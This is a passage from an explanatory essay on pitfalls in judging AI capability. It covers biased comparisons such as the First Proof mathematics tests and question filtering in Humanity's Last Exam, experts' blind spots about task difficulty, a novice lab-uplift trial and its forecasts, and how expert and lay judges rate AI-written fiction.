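A test that favoured AI in the same way would be just as easy to build. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in October 2026. About 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Anyone who turned them into an exam could announce that AI had scored 372 and mathematicians 0, because the problems were open and OpenAI published only its model's successes from about 4,000 attempted problems.

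The contributors also had far more time than the AI systems. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy estimated that their problem, about a type of lattice, had taken them four to five months of serious effort, spread over several years. Two AI systems produced essentially flawless proofs within the 24-hour limit. Another problem, on random processes, took three specialists four to five weeks and needed the right mix of people. ProofCouncil solved it by a different route and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the specialists had.

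Yet all four systems failed a problem on matroids that its contributors expected an advanced graduate student in the area to solve. They also failed one on von Neumann algebras that its contributors estimated would take a strong third- or fourth-year student two or three weeks. The Rasch formula assumes that one scale of difficulty fits everyone who takes the test. The problems' order of difficulty evidently differed between AI and people, so converting "6 out of 10" into a human rank is risky.

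The systems could also at best have drawn with the humans, because every problem came with a human solution and the score counted solutions. In the first batch, Tamara Kolda judged the best AI answer to her question correct and better than her own because it needed less computation, though she then found its main idea in an earlier paper. On a count of problems solved, that answer earned one point, the same as hers.

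Even the human total of ten is generous, because the contributors only partly solved one of the June problems. The task was to find the values of a probability *p* for which a certain inequality always holds. The contributors' main new argument proved it for values up to 10^−46, and they suspected that proving the full range, up to 1/3, might be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil passed with a partial answer that covered different values.

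Nobody has tested how many of the ten problems one mathematician could solve in 24 hours. A good mathematician might solve one or two close to their own work and make little headway on the rest. OpenAI suggested that an academic department with the right specialities could conceivably solve many of the first batch in a week, but it gave no data and had an interest in the comparison.

The headline is defensible in a narrower sense, because mathematicians had collectively proved three results in June that none of the four systems could prove. Castelvecchi also explained that the contributors had solved their own questions beforehand, so a careful reader could work out where the human score came from. But many people see only the headline, and "humans outperform AI" sounds as if both sides competed on equal terms.

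Other reporters described the same results differently. The headline of Howlett (2026), *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, used a school grade. Teachers usually set exams so that a well-prepared pupil gets most of the answers right, so a score of 60% or 70% means the pupil has fallen short. First Proof was not designed that way. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reported that seven out of ten problems had received a passing grade, meaning that at least one of the four systems solved each of the seven. That figure combines the systems' results, just as the human total combines the contributors' results.

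### Questions kept because AI failed them

Some test makers go further and discard questions that current models can answer. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Specialists in many fields wrote the questions, and the organisers tried each one on several leading models. A question reached human reviewers only if the models failed it, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice items. When the exam came out in early 2025, the leading models all scored below 10%. That November, Google reported a score of 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

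The filter keeps questions that the writer could answer and the models could not, so the specialists start near 100% and the models near 0, whatever their general ability. The filter therefore partly caused the low scores of early 2025, which did not show how often those models failed on specialist questions in general.

The Rasch formula can be used to estimate roughly how much filtering the questions lowers a system's score. Suppose half of the candidate questions have a difficulty of 0 and half a difficulty of 3. A system with an ability of 2 passes 57% of them. If the organisers keep only the questions it failed, its score on the finished test is 0. If they then run the same system again, unchanged, and each result is independent of the first run, it scores 35%, because some of the questions it failed were well within its ability. In practice the second score would rise less, since a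 model that lacks a fact on the first run will usually lack it on the second.

First Proof used a milder filter. Before choosing the June problems, the organisers tried the candidates on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes, to be confident that no standard approach or closely related published proof would settle them. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert recalls that the team checked about 20 candidates to see whether a model could already solve them or come close. The organisers discarded two at this stage, and the trial models solved none of the ten that went into the test.

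Such a filter could most disadvantage the models used in it. Momus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models used in the trials, and solved only one problem, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not used in them, solved five. These results are only weak evidence of such an effect, because Gemini may have been worse at mathematics and technical faults spoiled part of Momus's run.

Filtering the questions makes sense, because questions that every system passes no longer distinguish between systems, and questions that a model can answer by finding a published proof measure search more than reasoning. But the score should then be reported as "failed 94% of questions chosen because earlier models failed them", since "fails 94% of expert questions" is inaccurate.

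### When the edge of a field is the right place

An evaluator who wants to know whether AI can do a specialist's hardest work unaided has to test it on that work, since success on routine problems would not answer the question. Abouzaid and colleagues raised this question in February, writing that it was not yet clear how AI systems would do on research questions "without an expert in the loop". For this purpose, choosing one's own speciality is a strength, because only people who work at the edge of a field have problems whose answers they know but that are not online, and few others can tell a proof from a convincing imitation. One flawed June submission rested on a misquoted theorem, an error the organisers said would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate.

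Evaluators who rely on other people's reports instead of testing AI in their own speciality often have worse evidence. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, points out that most of the evidence on AI in mathematics does not come from controlled conditions. People announce successes and not failures, and often leave out how many attempts they made, what those attempts cost and how much human help the system had. Tao singles out First Proof as an independent assessment on new problems. Its organisers fixed the problems in advance and published the failures, so readers can calculate a success rate.

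AI still had considerable successes in mathematics in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample produced by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The 372 results followed in October. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). Alpöge had worked on the proof with Claude, and two organisations that support the Lean language endorsed it the next day.

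These results would have badly surprised an evaluator who had concluded from June's 6 out of 10 that AI was still well short of serious mathematics, but not all of them show what AI can do unaided. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Johnson that the model had refuted the 1946 conjecture without human input. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what a specialist and an AI system can do together, a combination that First Proof deliberately excludes.

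First Proof also tests only one part of research. Abouzaid and colleagues stress that mathematicians spend much of their effort finding the right question and building a framework for answering it. The contributors had done all of that before any AI system received a problem, so a high score would not show that AI can replace a mathematician. An engineer with a routine calculation would learn very little from a low score, because the test contains nothing that easy.

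Unlike an easier test, an edge test can show where a strong system breaks down. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the three unsolved problems in June tended to be further from anything in the published literature than the rest, but were not clearly harder. The referees noticed a related weakness in the proofs, which often covered routine steps in meticulous detail and difficult ones only briefly.

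## Misjudging what is hard for other people

An evaluator can't tell how much a success or failure reveals about an AI system without knowing how hard the task was. Specialists often judge difficulty by how hard the task feels to them, which changes with practice.

A beginner solving 6*x* + 66 = 81.90 has to work out that 6*x* means six times an unknown number, that they may do the same thing to both sides, and that they have to remove the 66 before the 6. Each step takes attention, so the beginner can usually say afterwards where they got stuck. After thousands of equations the steps merge, and the solver sees at once that the answer is 15.90 divided by 6. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) explains that experts are less likely than beginners to remember their own mental steps in a familiar task, because the steps have become automatic. The expert blind spot occurs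 when an expert looks back for signs of difficulty, finds few steps and little effort, and rates the task as easy.

*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) shows a small version of this developing. In the experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, were told the answers, and estimated what percentage of other students would know each one. By the third round, their own score had risen from 43% to 88%, and they took 4.2 seconds per question instead of 10.6. But their estimates had become slightly worse. They overestimated other students by 12 percentage points instead of 9, and the correlation between their estimates and the questions' real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

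As these students learned, they relied less on their own experience to judge what others would find hard, which contradicts the common explanation that people lean too heavily on their own knowledge. The problem was that their experience had become less informative. A question that someone struggles with for ten seconds is probably hard for others too, but once they have learned the answers, nearly every question feels quick. In the same series of experiments, getting people to rely less on their own knowledge did not make their estimates more accurate. Asking experts to imagine being a beginner may therefore help little, because they no longer have the information they would need.

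Experts also misjudge how long beginners take. In a 1999 experiment by Pamela Hinds, people predicted how long novices would need to complete a complex task, which was using voicemail on a mobile phone. Few people had used a mobile phone then. People with more expertise underestimated the novices' time by more.

### Stories and equations

The best-known evidence comes from school algebra. Suppose pupils must find the hourly wage of a waiter who works for six hours, adds $66 in tips and ends up with $81.90. A teacher can set this problem as a story, as a puzzle in words about an unknown number, or as the equation 6x + 66 = 81.90. *Teachers’ and Researchers’ Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning* (Nathan and Koedinger, 2000) gives the results of two groups of high-school pupils who had taken, or nearly finished, a year of algebra.

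| Form of the algebra problem | Correct, first group (76 pupils) | Correct, second group (171 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 59% | 60% |
| Words without a story | 54% | 48% |
| Equation | 37% | 29% |

The pupils did best on the story problems because they seldom turned them into equations. On more than half of them, they worked backwards, subtracting the tips from the total and dividing by the hours. Working backwards or guessing and checking gave the right answer about 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for manipulating symbols. Pupils left 30% of the equations blank.

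Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali report how 105 teachers ranked such problems, together with simpler arithmetic versions, from easiest to hardest for their pupils. High-school teachers thought algebra story problems would be the hardest. They reasoned that an equation was already "pure math", whereas a pupil had to understand a story and translate it into an equation before solving it. A mathematician might work that way, because for somebody who reads equations as easily as sentences, a story problem is an equation plus extra work.

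The researchers compared the rankings with pupils' results using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The high-school teachers scored 0. Middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics at university, scored 0.733. Six kinds of problem make 15 pairs, so if there were no ties, the middle-school teachers ordered 13 pairs correctly. With so few items, however, even 0.733 is only just statistically significant (p = 0.034).

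The two groups of teachers also taught children of different ages, which could explain the contrast without any blind spot. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, therefore studied 48 people training to teach in secondary schools. Whatever subject they planned to teach, those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to think pupils must master equations before they can solve story problems.

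In *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge*, Lo (2006) repeated the ranking task with 40 trainees and tested their algebra directly. Eighteen of the 20 trainees with higher algebra scores gave rankings statistically compatible with the blind-spot order, compared with 11 of the 20 with lower scores. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but more than half of the weaker group also fitted the pattern, so advanced knowledge can't be its only cause.

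Textbooks may also contribute to this misjudgment. Nathan and Koedinger found that the average difficulty ranking given by 67 teachers matched the order of topics in their schools' textbooks (tau = 0.867) more closely than it matched pupils' results (tau = 0.61). The books taught equations first and presented story problems as applications. People who have studied more mathematics have also spent more time with such books, and may have learned to think of later topics as harder. On this explanation, experts' misjudgments come more from learning a conventional order of difficulty, which nobody has checked against beginners' results, than from forgetting their own early struggles.

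### Experts who judge difficulty well

The same 67 teachers were right about much of what makes problems difficult. A tau of 0.61 is a fairly strong relationship, and 84% of them correctly ranked arithmetic problems as easier than algebra problems. They were wrong about the form of the problem. Expertise even helps in introductory physics, where graduate teaching assistants are better than beginners at telling which of two exam questions students will find harder. Experts can recognise many sources of difficulty, such as an extra step or a concept that students often confuse, without remembering what it was like to learn the material.

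Contact with learners may also help. In *Expert Blind Spot in Pre-Service and In-Service Mathematics Teachers* (Hellmann and Nückles, 2013), 34 trainees and 13 experienced teachers solved ten problems, then estimated how many pupils in a ninth-grade class would solve each one. The two groups solved the problems about equally well. On ordinary school problems, the trainees expected 60% of pupils to succeed, but only 44% did. On versions with clearer layouts or worked steps, the trainees' estimates were 7 percentage points too high. The experienced teachers' estimates were 6 points too high on the ordinary problems and almost exactly right on the clearer ones.

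The difference between the experienced teachers and the trainees was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that classroom experience cures the blind spot. With only 13 experienced teachers, a 95% confidence interval for their error on the ordinary problems runs from about 5 points too low to 16 points too high, which just reaches the trainees' error. Both groups' estimates also followed the effort they had felt themselves more closely than pupils' actual results. The experienced teachers may have had a better idea of the average pupil but still used their own effort to decide which problems were harder.

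An AI evaluator is usually more like the trainee. Leading chemists and programmers may never have watched dozens of beginners attempt the tasks they set, and they have no class results to correct a wrong impression.

### Discounted successes and over-weighted failures

An evaluator who underestimates a task's difficulty will misread both success and failure. Suppose the evaluator thinks an AI system is equally likely to be strong, with an ability of 2 on the Rasch scale used for the hard and easy question sets, or weak, with an ability of 0. The system attempts a task with a difficulty of 2, which a strong system would pass 50% of the time and a weak one 12%. An expert who finds the task easy puts its difficulty at 0, and so expects a strong system to pass 88% of the time and a weak one 50%.

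| Result | Probability that the system is strong, using the true difficulty | Probability according to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 81% | 64% |
| One failure | 36% | 19% |
| One success and one failure | 70% | 30% |

The expert learns too little from the AI's success, because they expect even a weak system to manage such an easy task, and too much from its failure. After seeing one success and one failure, the two evaluators reach opposite conclusions, although both reason correctly from their beliefs about how hard the task is.

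The table is based on the assumption that experts underestimate difficulty when they test AI. That is an inference from research on teachers and students, and it is most plausible for routine work. At the edge of a field, experts could overestimate difficulty instead. A number theorist knows which line of a proof needed a new idea and may be more impressed by it than a beginner, who sees only a page of symbols. Experts probably judge difficulty least reliably for the tasks they learned first and have done most often, which are also the tasks most people would want an AI system to help with.

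### What beginners can do with AI

The blind spot should also lead experts to expect too much of beginners who use AI. Suppose a job has 15 steps and a beginner must get every one right. An expert notices five of them, and correctly believes that the beginner succeeds at each 80% of the time alone and 95% of the time with AI. The expert therefore predicts that 33% of beginners will finish the job alone and 77% with AI. But the expert performs the other ten steps, such as recognising that something looks wrong, without thinking. The beginner succeeds at each of these 90% of the time, with or without AI, so the true success rates are 11% alone and 27% with AI.

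This expert has overestimated how often beginners succeed both with and without AI, and expects AI to raise their success rate by about 45 percentage points when it raises it by 16. AI multiplies the success rate by about 2.4 in both the forecast and reality, so the blind spot does not necessarily exaggerate AI's relative benefit to beginners. It would if beginners also needed expert knowledge to use the AI's advice.

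*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that allows a partial test. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of molecular biology tasks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

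In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected forecasts of these two figures from 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity specialists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The table gives each group's median forecast and the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the size of the trial.

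| Source of the figures | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Trial's planning assumptions | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The virologists expected far too much of beginners. Their forecast that 30% would complete all three core tasks implies that at least 30% would complete the hardest one. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports in its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that only 12% of the group without AI completed it. Hong and colleagues also say that the work was considerably harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot testing had suggested.

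Most of the virologists' extra error, though, came from overestimating how well beginners would do without AI. Their forecast was 23 points too high, while the superforecasters' was about one point too high. The virologists expected AI to add 10 points and the superforecasters expected 8, measured by the gap between each group's median forecasts with and without AI. Both groups overestimated AI's effect by a similar amount. The forecasts therefore fit the claim that experts underestimate how hard their work is for beginners, but they hardly support the claim that experts overrate AI's help more than other people do.

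Even the difference in overall optimism is uncertain. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the virologists and everyone else for the group without AI (p = 0.179) or the group with it (p = 0.065). The superforecasters also did not differ significantly from all the domain experts combined (p = 0.727 and 0.239). Superforecasters may have done better for reasons unrelated to laboratory skill. They are practised at starting from how often people succeed at difficult things, while virologists rarely have to estimate a beginner's chances as a percentage.

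The trial was small and successes were rare, so, as Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. A rough 95% interval calculated from the counts runs from a 10-point fall in the success rate with AI to a 7-point rise. This makes the 15-point gain in the overall forecast unlikely, but the 8-point gain that superforecasters predicted is only just outside the interval. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may well have helped somewhat.

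Experts can also overestimate how hard a task is for other people, as they did with cell culture. They expected it to be difficult because people traditionally learn it by working beside somebody experienced. Yet 55% of the group without AI completed it, many more than expected, compared with 69% of the group with AI (p = 0.059). The experts may have assumed that the way they learned the skill was the only way to learn it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and videos can show much of what a mentor would.

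Beginners overrated AI too. Between the second week and the eighth, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it was helping less. If people with almost no laboratory experience make the same mistake as virologists, expertise cannot fully explain it. Anyone who has seen an AI system give fluent answers may assume that beginners mainly lack answers.

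AI helps beginners much more when the whole task takes place on a computer than when it involves laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%, and that novices with AI often came close to human experts or outperformed them. An evaluator who predicted a large gain in both settings would have been right only about the computer tasks.

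The laboratory results also come from models that are now well out of date. After seeing the results, the forecasters gave median predictions for the group with AI of 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They had expected too much of the 2025 models and may have overcorrected by assuming that later models would add only a few points.

### Whether human difficulty applies to AI

An evaluator who knows exactly what people find hard might still misjudge what is hard for an AI system. People find tasks difficult because they can hold only a few things in mind at once, have had little practice, or lack dexterity. An AI model has read far more than any person and has no hands, so there is no general reason for tasks to have the same order of difficulty for it as for people.

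Suppose that task difficulty for people and task difficulty for AI are each normally distributed, and that a system passes every task whose difficulty for AI is less than 1 standard deviation above average. The system then passes 84% of all tasks. How often its results surprise a human evaluator depends on the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty.

| Correlation between human and AI difficulty | Fails a task 1 SD easier than average for people | Passes a task 2 SD harder than average for people |
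|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | less than 0.001% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 50% |
| 0 | 16% | 84% |

At a correlation of 0.9, failing an easy task would be almost conclusive evidence that the system was weaker than supposed, but at 0.5, even a system that passes half of the very hard tasks should fail an easy one now and then. Experts who have spent years assessing people are used to a correlation closer to 0.9. They know that a student who cannot do the basics cannot do the advanced work, so they may dismiss a system after one silly mistake. They may also make the opposite error and trust a system with simple work because it has done something brilliant. Neither error requires an expert blind spot, since someone who knew exactly how many people could do each task would make them too.

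The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI seems to be higher in some fields than in others. Human difficulty ratings predicted o4-mini-high's results on the Codeforces problems quite well, but the First Proof problems ranked differently in difficulty for AI than for people.

The contrast is sharper between different kinds of work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. It was one of the models available in the laboratory trial, where AI made no significant difference to how many beginners completed the core tasks. The trial measured beginners using AI, so it doesn't show how hard the tasks would be for a system that could carry them out itself. But the written score was easy to misread, because a person who can answer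 such questions has nearly always spent years in a laboratory, and among people a high score is therefore good evidence of practical skill. An AI model can get the same score without that experience, and cannot teach a beginner what the virologist learned by hand.

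## Judges less skilled than the work they judge

Many people who judge an AI system could not have done its work themselves, and some cannot check it either. Suppose an evaluator knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a test. One AI system gets 70% right and another 90%, and each is as accurate on the questions the evaluator can answer as on the rest. An evaluator who is aware of the gaps in their knowledge might accept any answer they can't fault. One who is unaware of them might believe a wrong answer to each remaining question, and mark a system wrong whenever it disagrees.

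| Evaluator | Score given to the 70% system | Score given to the 90% system |
|---|---|---|
| Knows every answer | 70% | 90% |
| Knows 60%, accepts the rest | 82% | 94% |
| Knows 60%, trusts their own wrong answers | 42% | 54% |

The last row assumes that the system never makes the same mistake as the evaluator. The trusting evaluator overrates both systems and the overconfident one underrates both, so low rank does not always favour the AI. But both evaluators see a gap of 12 points between the systems when the real gap is 20. If the better system were better only on questions they couldn't check, they would see no gap and might prefer whichever system wrote more fluently. Such an evaluator would have seen nothing wrong with the First Proof submission that rested on a misquoted theorem.

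### Marking better work than one's own

Kruger and Dunning argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that doing something well often takes the same skills as recognising when someone has done it well. For example, a reader has to know a grammatical rule to notice when a writer breaks it.

"Unskilled and Unaware of It" (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reports a study in which 84 students at Cornell University took a grammar test with 20 questions. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 10th percentile on average, but thought they had reached the 61st. Those in the top quarter scored at the 89th and guessed the 70th. Some weeks later, the researchers invited both groups back and gave each person five other students' tests to mark. The top group's marks correlated with the real scores at 0.66, compared with 0.37 for the bottom group. On average, the top group misjudged each test by 1.8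 questions and the bottom group by 3.5.

The students then looked at their own tests again and re-estimated their rank. The top group raised their estimates. They had first judged their own scores about right but assumed other students knew as much as they did, and they corrected this once they saw the others' answers. The bottom group did not lower their estimates, although the tests they had just marked had, on average, about four more correct answers than their own. They may have marked like the overconfident evaluator in the table, who treats every disagreement as the other party's mistake.

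The least skilled people overestimate themselves most, a finding known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, but the cause is disputed. *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), by Krueger and Mueller, attributes it to a general tendency for people to rate themselves above average, combined with regression to the mean. Regression occurs whenever two measures are imperfectly related. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, give the example of height and weight. The 25 shortest people in a group of 100 will not all be among the 25 lightest, so on average they rank higher for weight than for height, even though being short does not make people heavier.

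Suppose that all students guess that they are at the 65th percentile, whatever their ability. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12.5th percentile, would then overestimate themselves by about 52 points, and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 22. The actual errors in the grammar study were 51 and 19 points, so guesses that contain no self-knowledge would produce nearly the same pattern. McIntosh and Della Sala also describe an experiment by Burson and colleagues with a quiz so hard that people generally rated themselves low. The worst performers then estimated their rank fairly accurately, and the best greatly underestimated theirs.

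In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) replies that the effect shrinks somewhat but survives when researchers use one measure to sort people by skill and a separate one to check their self-estimates. Dunning also cites evidence that doesn't depend on ranks. When 95 medical students were tested on resuscitation, 36 failed. Only three of the 36 realised they had failed, but 17 did after watching themselves on video.

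McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) point out in *Skill and self-knowledge* that a separate measure of skill removes the effect of luck in the test scores, but people's guesses about themselves remain noisy. They had 151 people solve visual puzzles and rate their confidence after each one. Weak solvers were worse than strong solvers at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But they were also less confident, and their poorer insight did not explain why they overestimated their rank.

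This dispute is about why people misjudge themselves, whereas an evaluator of AI judges somebody else's work. The marking exercise tested judgments of other people's work directly. It involved no self-estimates, so the objection about regression does not apply to it in the same way. Only 36 students took part, marking five tests each, so the size of the difference between the groups is uncertain. Its direction is hardly surprising, since McIntosh and colleagues consider it almost inevitable that people who lack the information to answer a question also lack the information to tell whether they have answered it correctly.

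Their result on confidence suggests that many weak evaluators know they are unsure, and so might behave like the trusting evaluator. People who have learned a wrong rule are more likely to be overconfident. In Dunning's example, £100 invested for 20 years at 5% compound interest grows to £265, but some people confidently answer £200 because they add £5 a year. As evaluators, they would mark a correct AI answer wrong.

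People can also be good judges of things they can't do. Kruger and Dunning mention basketball coaches who cannot dunk and art appraisers who could never produce the calligraphy they value. Somebody who can't program can still run a program and see whether it works. Low rank is a greater handicap when the evaluator has no such check, as with a legal opinion or a summary of medical research.

### Trained writers and lay readers

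Fiction has no answer key, but researchers can ask skilled and less skilled readers to judge the same passages. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Virginia Woolf and Sally Rooney, and paid 28 trained writers to imitate them in passages of 200 to 450 words. Nearly all the writers held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. For each author they imitated, the writers received 20 sample extracts, a description of the style and a summary of what the passage should contain.

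The researchers gave the same instructions to three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now well out of date. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time.

Judges then compared a human passage with an AI passage on the same content. Without knowing which was which, they chose the better-written one and explained why. In a second task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. Three of the 28 writers and five of 131 college-educated lay judges read each pair, and the majority decided. Writers never judged their own work.

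| Task and type of AI | Experts chose AI | Lay judges chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted AI | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Better written, fine-tuned AI | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted AI | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 81.1% | 80.0% |

On writing quality, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs. The first figure combines three models. Before fine-tuning, the experts preferred GPT-4o's passages in only 12% of pairs, so the change was even larger for that model.

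The lay judges preferred AI writing in both conditions, but only slightly for the prompted models, where a majority chose AI in 56% of 150 pairs. That result could easily occur by chance if they had no preference. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, provide stronger evidence from 516 general readers and 28 trained ones, apparently the same writers. They counted each reader's choices separately instead of taking majorities. Their odds ratios imply that general readers chose the prompted AI passage as better written about 57% of the time, and trained readers about 27%. After fine-tuning, the figures were 70% and 58%, which narrowed the gap between the groups from about 31 percentage points to 12.

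### Disagreement about what is good

The earlier comparison of evaluators with AI systems put all skill on one scale. On that scale, a less skilled judge might have a lower standard than an expert or perceive quality less accurately, but neither difference can explain why the two groups preferred different passages. A lower standard doesn't affect a choice between two passages, because a strict judge and a lenient one who rank them the same way will choose the same one. Inaccurate perception pushes choices towards 50%, so if general readers had simply been unable to see why the human passages were better, they would have split evenly instead of consistently preferring the worse ones.

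Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers whether a human's passage or one from an AI that had only been prompted was closer to an author's style. General readers split about evenly, with no significant preference, while trained readers strongly favoured the human passage. The general readers therefore seem both to have missed a resemblance that trained readers could see and to have had different tastes.

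The judges' explanations support this. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay judges often praised a passage because it "flows well" or was "easier to follow", and called it moving or beautiful without saying what made it so. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against the lay judges' 79, and discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. They disliked passages that explained too much. Two faulted the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for this, and one found it condescending.

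Sometimes an expert liked a passage for a quality that a lay judge disliked. In one pair, an expert admired a narrator's idiosyncratic voice, full of internet slang, because it brought the main character to life. A lay judge had to reread that passage and preferred the other one for its simple language. In another case, an expert and a lay judge both preferred a fine-tuned model's imitation of Marilynne Robinson, but for different reasons. The lay judge picked out a beautiful image, and the expert explained how a series of similar clauses gave the prose its rhythm.

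Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such differences in what readers chose rather than what they said. They combined five datasets, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features per story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in mood. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer, then checked which features contributed most to its predictions.

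When the researchers sorted the readers into two groups by these features alone, most lay readers fell into one group and most critics and professional writers into the other. Readability, complex sentences and varied vocabulary mattered more to the first group, while the second cared more about range of themes, sentence rhythm, variety of rhetorical devices and emotional tone. Creative-writing students were divided between the two.

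This analysis is weakened by the fact that experts and lay readers mostly judged different stories. One group of lay readers compared short film synopses by a small AI model with synopses by ordinary writers, and preferred the AI's about 58% of the time. One group of experts preferred AI stories to fiction from *The New Yorker* about 2% of the time. A feature can predict preferences only if it varies among the stories a reader sees, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the stories. Chakrabarty and Dhillon avoided this problem by giving both groups the same passages. Their results and the statistical analysis therefore support each other, although neither study shows that changing one feature would change a reader's preference.

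An invented example shows how different priorities could produce the results of the writing experiment. Each passage gets a score for clarity and another for distinctive voice. The lay judge weights clarity at 70% and voice at 30%, and the expert does the reverse.

| Passage | Clarity | Voice | Lay judge's total | Expert's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Prompted AI | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
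| Fine-tuned AI | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both judges see every quality perfectly, but they disagree about whether the prompted AI writes better than the human. Fine-tuning adds the quality the expert cares about, and both then prefer the AI. The lay judge prefers it by more (0.7 to the expert's 0.3), as general readers did in the larger study.

If evaluators disagree in this way, an AI system has no single rank as a writer. It could rank at the 60th percentile by one set of priorities and the 20th by another, so evaluators would have to say which set they were using. A company that wants clear product descriptions could reasonably follow the lay judges, while the editor of a literary magazine would learn more from the experts.

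Differences in priorities are often hard to tell from differences in perception, because people can't value what they don't notice. A beginner who is happy with working code may not care how easy it will be to change later, or may not know to look for that. One test would be to point out the problem and see whether the beginner's verdict changes. Kruger and Dunning did something similar with logic problems. After about ten minutes of training, the weakest students could correctly judge whether their own answers were right on 9.3 problems out of 10, compared with 3.5 for weak students without training. Nobody has tried this with the lay judges of AI fiction. If a short lesson on voice and cliché made them choose like the experts, poor perception would explain more of the disagreement than taste does.

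Experts may also agree with each other for reasons other than accuracy. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the trained writers scored between 0.41 and 0.67 and the lay judges between 0.07 and 0.22. But most of the writers came from American MFA programmes, and one of them remarked that many students there "have the same canon". The human passages they compared with AI's were also by people with similar training. Even without knowing who wrote a passage, they could have favoured the kind of writing they had learned to produce.

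### Professional identity

Experts might judge AI harshly because they have higher standards or notice more faults, or because AI threatens their income or identity. These explanations are hard to separate because people near the top of a field usually make their living from it. Threat can't explain all expert severity, since the more skilled doctors also marked human trainees harshly, but it could make experts more severe when they judge AI.

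Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers a few weeks after the experiment. Before the interview, each writer received ten pairs of passages in which a judge had preferred AI to the writer's own work, and five in which the writer had preferred AI to a colleague's. One called the discovery "deeply distressing". Another, who had been pleased with their imitation of Roxane Gay, began to doubt "my own grasp over language". A third said "you want to always be picking the person", and was more disappointed by having chosen AI themselves than by other people choosing it.

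Several writers responded by judging writing less by the finished text and more by the process and human experience behind it. That is a reasonable view of literature, and some of them may have held it all along. But no AI system could meet this standard, however well it wrote, so a verdict based on it doesn't measure the quality of the system's prose.

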